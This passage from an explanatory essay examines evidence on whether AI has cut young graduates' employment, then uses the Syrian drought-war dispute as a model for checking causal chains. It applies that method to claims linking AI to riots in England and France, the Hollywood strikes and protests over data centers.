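Firms mostly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more of them. AI could explain this, but so could what the economists Rodgers and Kassens call a "low-hire, low-fire" economy, as the trade publication CIO Dive reported. Since 2022, firms in the ADP data have hired and lost fewer people at all ages and levels of exposure to AI. A hiring slowdown hurts newcomers most, and exposed occupations may have more newcomers in their early twenties because they more often require a degree. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in occupations that seldom require a degree, so the slowdown is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

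They also tested rival explanations by adding controls. The table shows the change in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, from November 2022 to June 2026.

| Controls | Relative change, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | 4.6 |
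| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Controlling for education halves the estimate, and with all three controls it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Whether to control for education is much like the question about income and war. The team argues that education may be part of how AI reduces employment, since language models are best at the kind of knowledge that schools teach. But they measured education in 2017, before ChatGPT existed, so the control can't be removing a consequence of AI. The problem is that no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so there are hardly any unexposed graduate jobs to compare with the exposed ones. If something else went wrong for young graduates after 2022, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic, it would be hard to distinguish from the effect of AI using this method.

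ADP's clients are not a random sample of employers, either. From 2022 to 2024, the gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was 13 points in the ADP data. It was 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with a plausible range that includes zero. The two sources agree closely on professional services, information and finance (23 and 21 points). In education, health and public administration, young people's employment grew much faster in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed according to the survey, but more slowly according to ADP. Part of the disagreement may come from changes in how the government weights its survey. Young people who would once have joined a firm in the ADP sample may also have found work elsewhere, in which case the payroll data would overstate the harm.

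### A decline that began before ChatGPT

A pre-trend is a difference between the compared groups that was already growing before the supposed cause began. In this invented example, ChatGPT launches exactly halfway through the period, and each group starts with 100 jobs.

| | Start | ChatGPT launch | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs | 100 | 94 | 88 |
| Other jobs | 100 | 99 | 98 |
| Gap | 0 | 5 | 10 |

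A researcher who starts counting at the launch finds that exposed jobs fell by 6 and other jobs by 1, which gives an estimate of

$$(88 - 94) - (98 - 99) = -5.$$

That looks like a loss due to AI. But the same sum for the period before the launch also gives −5:

$$(94 - 100) - (99 - 100) = -5.$$

The gap was growing just as fast before ChatGPT launched, so something other than AI was widening it then. If that trend would have continued without AI, AI had no effect on the gap, but the data can't show whether it would have continued. Perhaps firms had hired too many people during a boom and had finished correcting by the time of the launch, in which case AI could have caused all 5 points of the later growth.

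Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found a pre-trend of this sort in monthly records of American unemployment insurance claims. They estimated the risk of claiming benefits in 22 broad groups of occupations, of which construction was the least exposed to AI and computing and mathematics the most. Workers in exposed occupations normally have a much lower risk than other workers. This gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's launch, and disappeared in some quarters from 2023 to 2025. In the most exposed occupations, the risk leveled off after the launch, whereas it should have risen faster if ChatGPT were to blame.

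In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's launch, the US central bank began raising interest rates, which makes it more expensive for firms to expand. Frank and colleagues included a term in their model that let the effect of interest rates vary with an occupation's exposure to AI. With that term, exposure had no significant additional effect after the launch. Without it, the effect was large and highly significant. A study that dates the change to November 2022 and ignores interest rates will therefore find a large effect of AI in these data whether or not there was one.

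This is strong evidence against using ChatGPT's launch as a clean dividing line, but weaker evidence that interest rates caused the harm to employment. The US has a single interest rate, which rose during the same two years in which AI spread, so a model has little data for separating their effects. Unemployment claims also mostly miss the people in the ADP finding, because graduates who haven't found a job usually can't claim benefits.

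Frank and colleagues recognized this and examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates of the class of 2021 and later entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and again the difference appeared before ChatGPT's launch. Graduates whose courses overlapped more with what language models can do had shorter job searches after the launch, which one would not expect if AI had made their skills worthless. But the job histories end in December 2024 and the claims in October 2025, while the gap in the payroll data kept widening until at least June 2026.

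According to a review from Brookings, a research institute in Washington, Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that job advertisements for occupations exposed to AI also began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and argued that interest rates fit that timing better than AI does.

The ADP team replied in a short note from February 2026, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. The note used an existing measure of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates, and found that occupations exposed to AI are on average less sensitive than others. Construction, for instance, depends heavily on interest rates and has little exposure to AI. But the measure ignores age, and economists estimated it from rate changes before 2020 that acted mainly through industries making goods. It may be a poor guide to how the 2022 rate increases affected young office workers.

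The same note reports that, with the firm controls in place, the decline in exposed jobs becomes significant only in 2024, and it concedes that other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier decline. A decline that begins in 2024 is easier to connect with AI, because the models of 2022 could do very little of an office worker's job. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, has called the early start of the decline somewhat surprising for that reason. The decline is also smaller when measured from 2024 than from November 2022.

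The August revision adds an argument about the pandemic. Exposed occupations, many of which people could do from home, did unusually well in 2020. Their relative position rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level, lost that gain by November 2022, and has since fallen about 17 points below that level. The pre-trend therefore looks more like a boom that ends than the steady slide in the invented example. The end of the boom can't explain the later decline, which continued for more than three years, including after interest rates had started to come down, but working from home or pandemic schooling still might.

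Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used US government records linking employers to their workers to compare industries in each state. Over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's launch, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. Interest-rate shocks may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline. She also found some signs of earlier shifts around the start of the pandemic, but the drop in hiring came immediately after the launch.

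An immediate drop is hard to explain by AI taking over the work, because few firms could have reorganized around a new chatbot within a quarter. Employers might have stopped hiring in anticipation, but Frank and colleagues cite a randomized experiment that suggests otherwise. Employers who saw evidence of what AI could do raised their estimates of how much white-collar work it could automate, but did not change their hiring plans.

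Meng and Chen applied the same kind of exposure comparison to recessions that happened before generative AI existed. They measured how much more employment fell among young workers than among older ones in exposed industries, relative to the same gap in other industries. This relative decline was about 15% after the 2001 recession, 18% after the recession of 2008–2009, and 16% in the recent period. So a high exposure score partly identifies industries where young workers lose out in any downturn. In the earlier episodes, however, exposed industries also cut older workers, whereas this time older workers' employment held up or grew slightly, though the estimate is imprecise. The recent decline is also larger than is typical outside recessions. These results don't rule out an effect of AI, but they show that a gap of this size can arise without it.

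### Studies that find no effect

Other researchers have found little harm to employment. In October 2026, the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center that regularly updates its analysis, found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) studies the group people worry about most, in the months when it should be most vulnerable. It measures unemployment in June, July and August 2026 among Americans aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. In earlier years, unemployment in this group was nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year, so a comparison with spring would have made a normal seasonal rise look like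 an effect of AI. Unemployment did not spike compared with previous summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when the count included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one, which raises the rate by almost two percentage points.

Fairlie and Wu chose the summer of 2026 because it may be the first in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to show up. This is reasonable, but it depends on AI not having affected earlier years. If AI was already making it harder for graduates to find work in 2024 and 2025, comparing 2026 with those summers will understate the harm. An earlier baseline would run into the pandemic. Fairlie and Wu acknowledge that choosing a base year is difficult.

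A Census Bureau working paper from the same month, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), reports that new graduates in the most exposed subjects had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower. The two results may be compatible. Fairlie and Wu's main comparison covers all recent graduates, so a loss in some subjects could fail to show up in the average. And a graduate who takes lower-paid work in another sector, as the Census Bureau finds some did, doesn't count as unemployed.

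The Danish studies by Humlum and Vestergaard come closest to comparing workplaces that differ in their use of AI, because they combine surveys of workers with government records. Their second round found that nearly everybody used chatbots in workplaces that supported it, but found no measurable effect on earnings, as Frank and colleagues report. Users did earn more than non-users, but they had done so before ChatGPT, which is just what one would expect when people choose whether to adopt. On its own, an effect of zero on earnings says little about hiring, since in the ADP data firms adjusted how many people they employed and left base pay roughly alone. But Humlum and Vestergaard also looked at young workers. Denmark has had a decline in early-career employment too, and it is no greater in workplaces that encourage the use of AI, according to Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement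 Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*

That is probably the most direct evidence against AI as the cause, since a firm that replaces beginners with AI should be using AI. It would not show harm that works through the whole market, for example if firms that use AI heavily took business from firms that don't, and the firms that lost business stopped hiring.

### What a null result rules out

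Like Buhaug's failed replication, a study that finds no significant effect of AI on employment does not show that the effect is zero. It is more useful to estimate how large a job loss the result cannot rule out, as Meng and Chen tried to do.

They started from how much people use AI. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans reported using generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours, and saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours by doing so. An hour of work with AI therefore saves roughly 0.36 of an hour. Suppose that employers convert every saved hour into lost jobs. Meng and Chen write the effect on employment $L$ in an occupation as

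$$\Delta \log L = -q\,a,$$

where $a$ is the share of the occupation's work that people do with AI, and $q$ says how strongly employment responds. For small changes, a change in the logarithm is about the same as a percentage change. Full conversion of saved time into lost jobs means $q = 0.36$. If the workers in an occupation use AI for 10% of their time, they save 3.6% of it, and their employer cuts 3.6% of the jobs.

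Meng and Chen then re-estimated the Budget Lab's comparison with data from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey that Fairlie and Wu also used. The largest response compatible with the data was $q = 0.39$. In the example, the data rule out a loss of more than about 3.9% of the jobs, but not a loss of 3.6%. So a finding of "no clear effect" is compatible even with the extreme case, in which employers turned every saved hour into fewer jobs. A second comparison, based on work by Bharat Chandar, gave an upper bound of 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.35.

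The result depends on Meng and Chen's assumptions that people use AI in proportion to the exposure scores, that employment responds equally strongly in every occupation, and that displaced workers don't move into the comparison group. They acknowledge choosing some details of the method after seeing the results. Also, 0.39 is close to 0.36, and when they removed an earlier trend in the data, the bound ranged from 0.37 to 0.39 depending on where the trend started. Somewhat better data could exclude full conversion, but excluding the more realistic case, in which employers convert half of the saved time, would require much better data.

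The same numbers also give less reason to fear mass job loss, at least for this period. If workers save about 2% of their hours and employers turn all of that time into job cuts, about 2% of jobs would disappear over several years in which employment also changed for other reasons. That effect would be hard to detect, but it would still put a great many people out of work. It would be larger if employers cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do later, since those cuts don't depend on hours saved today. If people come to use AI for 30% of their work, the same response per hour would produce job losses large enough for any survey to detect.

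### Weaker kinds of evidence

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated in a report that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. They calculated the expected number, about 33.4 million, by extending the growth of 2005 to 2019 in a straight line to the present. The actual number is about 31.9 million. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, covered the report for the news site Axios and added that AI might be to blame.

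That line is the counterfactual. It assumes that without AI, white-collar employment would have kept growing as it did before the pandemic, and there is no comparison group to test this assumption. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, so fewer than half of the missing jobs are jobs that people once had. The other 800,000 are projected growth that did not happen. A different starting year would change the total, and so would any slowdown unrelated to AI. The report lists higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible contributors. The count of 700,000 is more informative, especially since the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs in the same period, but it starts just after that boom.

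Employers' own explanations for job cuts are also weak evidence. Frank and colleagues describe "AI washing", in which executives blame AI for layoffs or hiring freezes that they ordered to cut costs, correct overhiring or cope with poor results. Blaming AI makes a company sound modern and spares it from looking badly run for having hired too many people in 2021. Fairlie and Wu report that the investor Marc Andreessen called AI a convenient scapegoat for downsizing and said that until December 2025 it wasn't good enough to do the jobs that firms were cutting. He invests in technology companies, so he has his own reasons to say this.

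Layoff announcements also miss most of what the payroll data show. Employers announce layoffs, but they rarely announce a decision not to replace a junior analyst who left. Separations among young workers in exposed occupations have fallen since 2022, at least as much as in other occupations. A tally of layoffs that employers attribute to AI could therefore include many that AI didn't cause and omit most of the jobs lost to AI. AI may still have caused some layoffs, since a study of unemployment claims in California found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among graduates in exposed jobs. An employer's statement would be stronger evidence if the firm could say which tool took over which tasks and when, and if it had not made similar cuts in departments that don't use the tool.

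Workers are in a worse position than employers to judge whether AI has reduced employment. *Looking for the Ladder*, the version of Iscenko and Millet's paper that the Economic Innovation Group published on its website, cites surveys in which most recent graduates find the job market hard and believe that AI is reducing entry-level positions in their field. Graduates can tell from repeated rejections that the market is bad, but not whether an employer bought an AI tool, lost a client or froze hiring because borrowing became expensive. They have also read the same headlines about AI as everybody else. Such surveys measure fear of AI, which matters for the claim that fear drives protest, but they can't show that the fear is justified.

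People are more reliable about what they do themselves. The savings of 1.4% to 2.2% of working hours in Meng and Chen's benchmark come from workers' estimates. Even these could be quite inaccurate, because hardly anybody times the same task both with and without AI.

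## Checking a claimed chain of causes link by link

Suppose AI has left some young graduates without jobs. Anyone who blames AI for a riot still needs separate evidence for each step between their unemployment and the riot. Claims that a widespread cause led to one particular event nearly always involve a chain in which A led to B, B led to C, and C led to the harm. Often there is good evidence for one of the steps, and people accept the others because the story sounds right.

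Suppose a café closes in June and its owner blames the roadworks that began outside in March. She says the roadworks kept customers away, that fewer customers meant lower takings, and that the lower takings closed the café. The first step in checking this is to write each link as a separate claim, because someone who accepts the whole story may doubt one part of it. The second is to estimate the size of each effect. "Fewer customers" could mean five a day or a hundred, and most cafés can survive losing five. The third is to look for evidence that would appear only if the link held. If trade collapsed on weekdays, when workers closed the pavement, but held up on Sundays, when no one was working, the roadworks probably mattered. The fourth is to check the order of events, since roadworks that began in March can't have started a decline that began the previous autumn. The last is to name the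 rival explanation, perhaps a cheaper café that opened opposite in February, and check it the same way.

Asking what you would see only if the link held does most of the work, and a little probability shows why. Write $L$ for "the link holds" and $E$ for a piece of evidence. Then

$$\frac{P(L \mid E)}{P(\text{not } L \mid E)} = \frac{P(L)}{P(\text{not } L)} \times \frac{P(E \mid L)}{P(E \mid \text{not } L)}.$$

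Suppose the Sunday pattern has a 60% chance of appearing if the roadworks hurt trade and a 10% chance if they didn't. Seeing it multiplies the odds that they did by six, so even odds become six to one. But the café would almost certainly have had a bad spring whatever made it close, so the ratio of the two chances is close to 1 and learning about the bad spring barely changes the odds. Much of what people offer as evidence in arguments about social harms is likewise about as likely under one explanation as another.

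### Drought and the Syrian war

The best-known chain in the climate dispute is about Syria, where a severe drought hit the northeastern farming region a few years before protests in early 2011 turned into a civil war. In *Climate change in the Fertile Crescent and implications of the recent Syrian drought*, Kelley, Mohtadi and colleagues (2015) argued that human-caused warming had made such a drought more likely, that the drought had driven as many as 1.5 million people off the land, and that their arrival in the cities had contributed to the unrest. Barack Obama, John Kerry and Prince Charles made similar claims that year.

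In *Climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited* (2017), Selby, Dahi and colleagues examined each link in the claimed chain from climate change through drought and migration to the war, and rejected them all. They checked whether the figures were right, whether the places matched, whether migration during the drought departed from its earlier trend, what else could have caused the migration, and whether the protesters' demands had anything to do with drought.

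Selby and colleagues ran into trouble before they reached the first link, because the claim didn't specify how much the drought had mattered. Kelley's team had written at different points that the drought had a "catalytic effect", that it may have been a primary or a substantial factor, and that it "contributed". In an article for general readers, the World Economic Forum's *Was climate change a factor leading to Syria's civil war?* (2015), they said that whether it was a primary or substantial factor "is impossible to know". Selby and colleagues objected that nobody can refute a claim that climate contributed by some unstated amount. In *Climate War in the Middle East?* (2018), a review of the dispute, Ide replied that this is true only when a country is studied by itself, and that comparing many cases can show how much drought matters. Ide is right, but we still can't tell from an average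 across cases how much drought mattered in Syria.

**From warming to drought.** Nobody disputes that northeastern Syria was extremely dry in the winter of 2007–08. Qamishli got 25% of its normal rainfall and Deir ez-Zor 12%. Kelley's team found a drying trend since 1931 across the Fertile Crescent, which includes parts of 14 other countries, and concluded that warming had made a drought this severe more than twice as likely. When Selby and colleagues reanalyzed the data, only 5 of the 25 weather stations showed significant drying, even by a lenient standard. For the region as a whole, the trend from 1931 to 1998 was not significant. Most of the drying happened from 1999 to 2008, a decade that ended with the drought the trend is supposed to explain.

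*The Syrian Climate-Migration-Conflict Nexus* (Angermayr, Anthony and colleagues, 2023), a summary of 25 articles on the dispute, reports that Kelley's team answered that the recent drying lies outside the range of natural variation. Ide found that other recent work tended to support Kelley, and rated the link plausible but unproven. Even if the link holds, it proves less than people concluded from it. If warming doubles how often such droughts happen, half of them would have happened anyway, and nobody can tell whether this was one of them.

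A related mistake is to show that drought affects conflict and then write as if this showed that warming does. Hulme, one of Selby's co-authors, points out in *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage* that the experts Mach's team questioned in 2019 were judging the influence of climate in the broadest sense, including natural droughts and El Niño. Their central estimate, that climate had influenced about 5% of conflict risk over the past century, therefore does not isolate the effect of greenhouse gases. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI by treating evidence about social media or data centers as evidence about AI.

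**From drought to failed farms.** Barley in Syria depends on rain, while farmers water cotton from wells and rivers, so comparing the two crops helps show the drought's effect. *Climate Change and the Syrian Civil War, Part II* (Selby 2019) reports that in 2008 barley production fell by 67% nationally and by 76% in Hasakah, the northeastern province at the center of the story, while cotton showed no visible drop. That contrast is hard to explain unless the drought did real damage.

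The damage was brief, though. Wheat and barley were back near their long-term trend in 2009, which was still a dry year. Satellite images show that farmers had replanted nearly all the fallow cropland by 2010, and *Drylands as frontlines of adaptation* (Eklund, 2026) contrasts this recovery with accounts of a collapse. Farming had also begun to struggle earlier, with cotton production peaking in 2000 and cereal yields per hectare declining from 2001. Parts of western Syria that had no severe drought also had poor harvests in 2008.

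Selby and colleagues name several possible causes other than the drought. In May 2008 the government removed fuel subsidies, and fuel prices rose by 342% overnight. A year later it removed fertilizer subsidies too. A 2007 law let landowners end tenants' contracts immediately, and a severe late frost hit the 2008 wheat crop. The American embassy in Damascus attributed Hasakah's poor wheat harvest that year mostly to the frost.

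But a rival explanation has to pass the same tests, and the timing counts against fuel prices. Wheat is a winter crop that Syrian farmers harvest around the start of summer, so a price rise in May came too late to do much to the 2008 harvest. The harvest then recovered in 2009, after a full season of expensive fuel. Fuel prices may still have persuaded people to give up farming, but that is a claim about the next link in the chain.

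**From failed farms to migration.** The 1.5 million figure comes from a short humanitarian news report that quoted one Syrian official. Selby and colleagues guess that the official meant people affected by the drought, a number the United Nations put at 1.3 million. Using government figures, the UN estimated that 40,000 to 60,000 families had migrated. The 1.5 million figure looks so much larger partly because it counts people rather than families. Ide converts 40,000 to 65,000 families into about 332,000 to 539,000 people, which makes the popular figure roughly three to four and a half times too high.

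Ide found problems with how both sides used migration figures. Kelley's team defended their work by citing a UN document for 300,000 displaced families, but Ide found no such number in it. Selby's team argued that the drought's effect must be smaller than the UN estimate, since many people left the northeast every year anyway. But Ide cites a study that takes the estimate to cover only the additional migrants, and adds that more families probably left after the UN had counted.

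Migration from the northeast has to be compared with other sources of urban growth. Between 2000 and 2005, about 135,000 Syrians a year were already moving from the countryside to the towns. About 1.5 million Iraqi refugees had also arrived. Selby and colleagues roughly estimated that migrants from the northeast made up 4% to 12% of urban growth from 2003 to 2010, whereas Kelley's paper implied about half.

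Angermayr and colleagues report that in later surveys, former farmers named drought as a reason for leaving, but few of those surveyed had left during the worst drought years. The reasons people give are evidence, but these people had lived through a drought, a price shock and a war, and the one they now think of first may not be the one that made them leave.

The link from migration to revolt is the most politically charged, and it had the least evidence behind it. Kelley's paper gave it two paragraphs and a quotation from one displaced farmer. Christiane Fröhlich, one of Selby's co-authors, interviewed Syrian refugees in Jordan, many of them from around Dara'a, the southern town where mass protests began. In 32 interviews, only one person said migrants from the northeast had taken part in the early unrest. Others said the migrants kept to their work and went home when the trouble started.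 Peter Gleick, whose 2014 article had linked drought to the war, replied that so few interviews had no scientific validity. That is too harsh, because although 32 interviews can't establish a percentage, the subject would probably have come up in more than one of them if migrants had been prominent in the protests.

Local notables in Dara'a presented the president's envoy with 13 demands, including political freedoms, the removal of the governor and an apology to families he had offended. None was about drought or migrants. Two concerned the price of fuel and new laws on land sales, which fits the rival economic explanation better than the climate one. Selby and colleagues conclude that the migrants weren't a significant part of the unrest. Ide accepts that the migrants may not have marched, but notes that they could still have contributed by crowding schools and job markets, which would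 have made other people angrier. Nobody had tested that possibility at the time.

In 2020, Ash and Obradovich tested whether drought in Syria had led to protests by driving migration, using satellite images of night-time lights to track where people had gone. According to a summary by Angermayr and colleagues, places under drought stress grew darker, as one would expect if people were leaving, and had no more protests than elsewhere. Sunni Arab areas that had grown brighter did have more protests, as one would expect if migration led to unrest where people arrived. But the general association between brighter lights and protest disappeared when Ash and Obradovich added controls. Lights are also a crude way to count people, because gas flares at oil refineries shine at night too.

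Kelley's team and Gleick both complained that Selby's team had attacked a claim they never made. *Climate change and the war in the Syria*, a geographer's post on the blog Geographical Imaginations, quotes Kelley's team as saying they had called climate only "one of many contributing factors", and Gleick as calling the stronger version a strawman. Their complaint is partly fair. Selby's article does say that nobody serious believes climate was the sole cause, but Kelley's own paper used the phrase "primary factor", and readers took it up.

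The third reply, Hendrix's *A comment on "climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited"* (2017), is the most useful for judging such claims. Hendrix found the evidence that warming contributed to the drought convincing, agreed that the later links were weak, and pointed out that the drought also hit Jordan, Lebanon and Cyprus, where no widespread violence followed. Most research in the field shows that climate shocks raise the probability of conflict. When people apply that result to one war, they tend to take it to mean that the war wouldn't have happened without the shock, which researchers can almost never show. Hendrix also worried that correcting the Syrian story would help those who deny climate change, and Selby's team answered that careless claims carry the same risk.

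By 2026 the dispute had cooled but remained unresolved. Eklund, after about a decade of work on it, considers the evidence for the main claims inconclusive and thinks it more useful to study how people in dry regions cope. That may well be the better question for an aid agency. On attribution, studies since 2015 have left no doubt that the drought happened, cut the migration estimate by two thirds or more, and found very little evidence that the migration led to revolt.

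### Why long chains weaken

Kelley's team put the most effort into the link between warming and drought and the least into the link between migration and revolt. That was natural, as most of them were earth scientists, but the effort should have been reversed. A chain can't be more probable than its least probable link. If the last link has a 20% chance of being true, proving the first one still leaves the whole chain at 20% or less.

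Chains get weaker as they get longer, too. Suppose someone argues that employers are giving beginners' tasks to AI, that they therefore hire fewer beginners, that more young people are out of work as a result, that these young people blame the government, and that this brings them into the street. Give each of the five steps a 70% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all five are true is

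$$0.7^5 \approx 0.17.$$

So a person who thinks each step is likely should still put the odds at nearly five to one against the whole story. This is easy to miss because each added step also adds detail, which makes the story more convincing.

Sizes shrink in the same way. Say that a rise of one standard deviation in the use of AI by employers raises youth unemployment by 0.3 of a standard deviation, that the same rise in unemployment raises anger by 0.3, and that the same rise in anger raises protest by 0.3. These are respectable effects by the standards of social science. Through all three links, the effect of AI on protest is

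$$0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.027$$

of a standard deviation. If towns differ in their yearly number of protests by a standard deviation of 5, that comes to 0.135 of a protest a year, or about one extra protest every seven years. No ordinary study could detect it.

This arithmetic has limits, and people who dislike a claim can abuse it. The 17% assumes that the links are independent, when what one needs is the chance of each link given that the earlier ones hold:

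$$P(\text{all}) = P(L_1)\,P(L_2 \mid L_1)\,P(L_3 \mid L_1, L_2)\cdots$$

If employers are handing over beginners' work to AI on a large scale, fewer openings and more unemployed young people become much more likely. If the first link has a 70% chance and each of the four later links has a 90% chance given the links before it, the whole chain has a 46% chance. The links can also depend on each other in ways that lower the figure. For example, the firms that adopt AI first may be growing, and growing firms hire.

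A harm can also come about by several paths. If three separate chains each have a 17% chance of being true, there is a 42% chance that at least one of them is. That figure would be lower if the chains share a link, as chains about unrest usually do, since they all end with people deciding to march. Effect sizes add across paths, so three paths of 0.027 each total 0.081. Multiplying sizes along a chain also assumes that each effect is linear, but a crowd may tolerate many grievances and then riot over one more.

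Finally, a weak chain is no proof that the total effect is small. John Snow knew that the water was killing people while several links were still a blank. If someone can compare the rate of harm with and without the cause, the comparison counts for more than any multiplication. The arithmetic is for cases in which nobody has made such a comparison and the chain is all there is. (Where data on an intermediate step exist, researchers can estimate what passes through it, which is the subject of the next section.)

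### Three claims about AI and unrest

The claim that AI is causing unrest combines at least three causal chains, and evidence for one does not support the others. The last column of the table gives, for each chain, the kind of evidence that would be hard to explain unless that chain held.

| Claim | Links | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made or AI-ranked content stirs up unrest | AI makes or promotes the content; future rioters see it; they believe it; otherwise they would have stayed at home | Targets and slogans that match the content; rioters who saw it before they went out |
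| AI's economic effects feed unrest | AI costs people work or income; they grow angry; they protest | More protest among people whose prospects AI has hurt than among equally poor people whose prospects it hasn't |
| People protest against AI itself | An AI product or building arrives; people object to it; they protest | The protesters' own demands; no such protest against a similar project without AI |

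**Content in England, 2024.** On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in northwest England. Within hours, people on social media shared a false, Muslim-sounding name for the attacker and called him an asylum seeker who had come by boat. He was born in Cardiff. The next evening a crowd in Southport attacked a mosque and the police guarding it, and over the following week rioters elsewhere attacked mosques and hotels housing asylum seekers.

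Some links in this chain have good evidence. The false story came before the first riot, and the choice of target fits it, since the mosque had no connection to the crime. Many people also had the chance to see the story. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported in July 2025 that false or unfounded claims about the attacker had drawn 155 million impressions on X in under two weeks. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a British think tank, found that X had listed the false name among its trending topics and that TikTok had suggested it as a search.

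AI's role is narrower than social media's. As far as anyone knows, a person made up the false name and typed it. AI-generated anti-Muslim images also circulated, but nothing indicates that they drew anyone onto the streets who would otherwise have stayed home. That leaves the ranking software that decides which posts people see. There is no figure for how many more people saw the false name because of this software than would have seen it in a feed that showed the newest posts first. Impression counts also include every time a post appears on a screen, even if the viewer doesn't believe it or lives far from Southport.

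The lie probably helps to explain how quickly the first riot began and where, but it explains less about the week of riots, which continued after the lie was corrected. The police had already said where the attacker was born, and on 1 August a judge allowed the press to publish his real name. Rioting still spread, and on 4 August a crowd tried to burn a hotel near Rotherham with asylum seekers inside. The obvious alternative explanation for the later riots is anger about immigration that existed before the lie. In 2025 the police inspectorate also pointed to deprivation and falling trust in the police.

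The committee blamed business models that reward engaging posts whether or not they are true. It concluded that the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on internet harms, would have made little difference that summer even if it had been fully in force. It also asked for a law covering generative AI platforms and for research into how ranking software amplifies harmful content. That autumn, the government declined to legislate, saying the Act already covers AI-made content that users share, and left the decision on research to the regulator, Ofcom. The effect of ranking is the link with the least public evidence, and only the platforms have the data to measure it, though one can defend the government's response as a division of labor.

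In France in 2026, by contrast, the unrest began before the fake videos appeared. Students had been protesting since mid-September, and in October demonstrations over living costs and public services turned into some of the worst rioting in decades. A Russian network known as Operation Overload then released videos that imitated Western news outlets, some falsely claiming that migrants had raped protesters or that terrorist attacks were imminent. The network is known to clone experts' voices with AI. The Straits Times (2026), in *Covert Russian network exploited French riots on social media*, describes an internal European Union assessment, seen by Reuters, that covered 7 to 21 October. The assessment found no evidence that Moscow or anybody else had instigated or escalated the protests, and it called the network's activity opportunistic exploitation.

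The content of the videos supports that reading. Videos about a riot can't have started it. And if the videos had driven people to protest, we would expect the unrest to target migrants, as it did in England, but the demonstrators complained about prices and services.

The EU's experts were looking for foreign interference, so AI could have played a role that their assessment wasn't designed to find. French users can make AI videos too, and ranking software promotes French posts as readily as Russian ones. On foreign interference itself, Euronews' *No evidence foreign powers sparked Europe's riots, but they exploited them* (2026) reports the same finding for the riots across Europe, and that Brussels declined to act for lack of evidence. InternetUA's *ЄС розслідує можливе поширення проросійських фейків під час заворушень у Франції* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report,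 says that a senior European intelligence official also described the Russian effort as mainly reactive and online, but that French investigations were then at an early stage.

View counts don't measure influence, though people often quote them as if they did. The Straits Times reports, citing a French foreign ministry document, that from 16 to 18 October the ten most-viewed posts about the riots from pro-Russian accounts on X got 2.8 million views. The top ten from accounts tied to the American MAGA movement got more than 49 million, and the top ten from Israeli officials, media and influencers got more than 35 million. Presumably a large share of those viewers were far from France. President Macron criticized leaders who had commented on the riots on the basis of AI videos. Misleading people abroad is itself a harm, but it isn't a cause of rioting in Paris.

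A video could also mislead without being made by AI. InternetUA reports that an account with 5,000 followers posted footage of protesters throwing fireworks and got almost 6 million views. The footage was filmed in Tbilisi, the capital of Georgia, in 2024. The reach of such a small account suggests that something amplified the clip. Ranking software is the obvious candidate, but reposts by a few large accounts would have had the same effect.

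**Economic effects.** The French protests are also the usual example for the claim that AI's effect on jobs feeds unrest. There is some evidence for the first link, from AI to lost work, but it is mostly American and contested. The next two links, from lost work to anger and from anger to protest, are plausible in general, but for AI they are assumed.

A better test could follow the comparison of Syrian barley and cotton. If AI's effect on jobs drove the blockades, French pupils training for office work that AI can do should have joined in larger numbers than equally poor pupils training as nurses or electricians. If both groups joined equally, that effect is unlikely to have been the cause. Nobody seems to have made this comparison yet. A chain that runs through fear doesn't require actual job losses, because people can fear for jobs that AI never takes. But it would need evidence that the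 pupils were worried about AI, and demands about crumbling schools and too few teachers don't provide it.

When people say they are protesting against AI, the causal chain is short and their own words are good evidence for most of it. In September 2025, a few campaigners went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London, demanding that the companies stop racing to build more powerful systems. The strikes would not have happened without AI, but they were small and hurt nobody except the strikers, so a causal link can be nearly certain even when the effect is very small.

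Larger disputes have more mixed causes. The Hollywood writers who struck for 148 days in 2023 wanted limits on AI, but they also wanted better pay and more writers per show, and might have struck for those alone. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a huge data-center project after weeks of opposition from residents, who objected mainly to how much water and electricity it would use in a desert city. The local ballot measures against data centers are similar to the Tucson case.

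In these cases, the uncertain link is between AI and the data center. Data centers also store photographs, stream films and run ordinary business software, and companies were building them long before ChatGPT. To blame AI for the fight in Tucson, a researcher would need to know how much of the planned capacity was for AI, and whether the developer would have wanted the site without AI.

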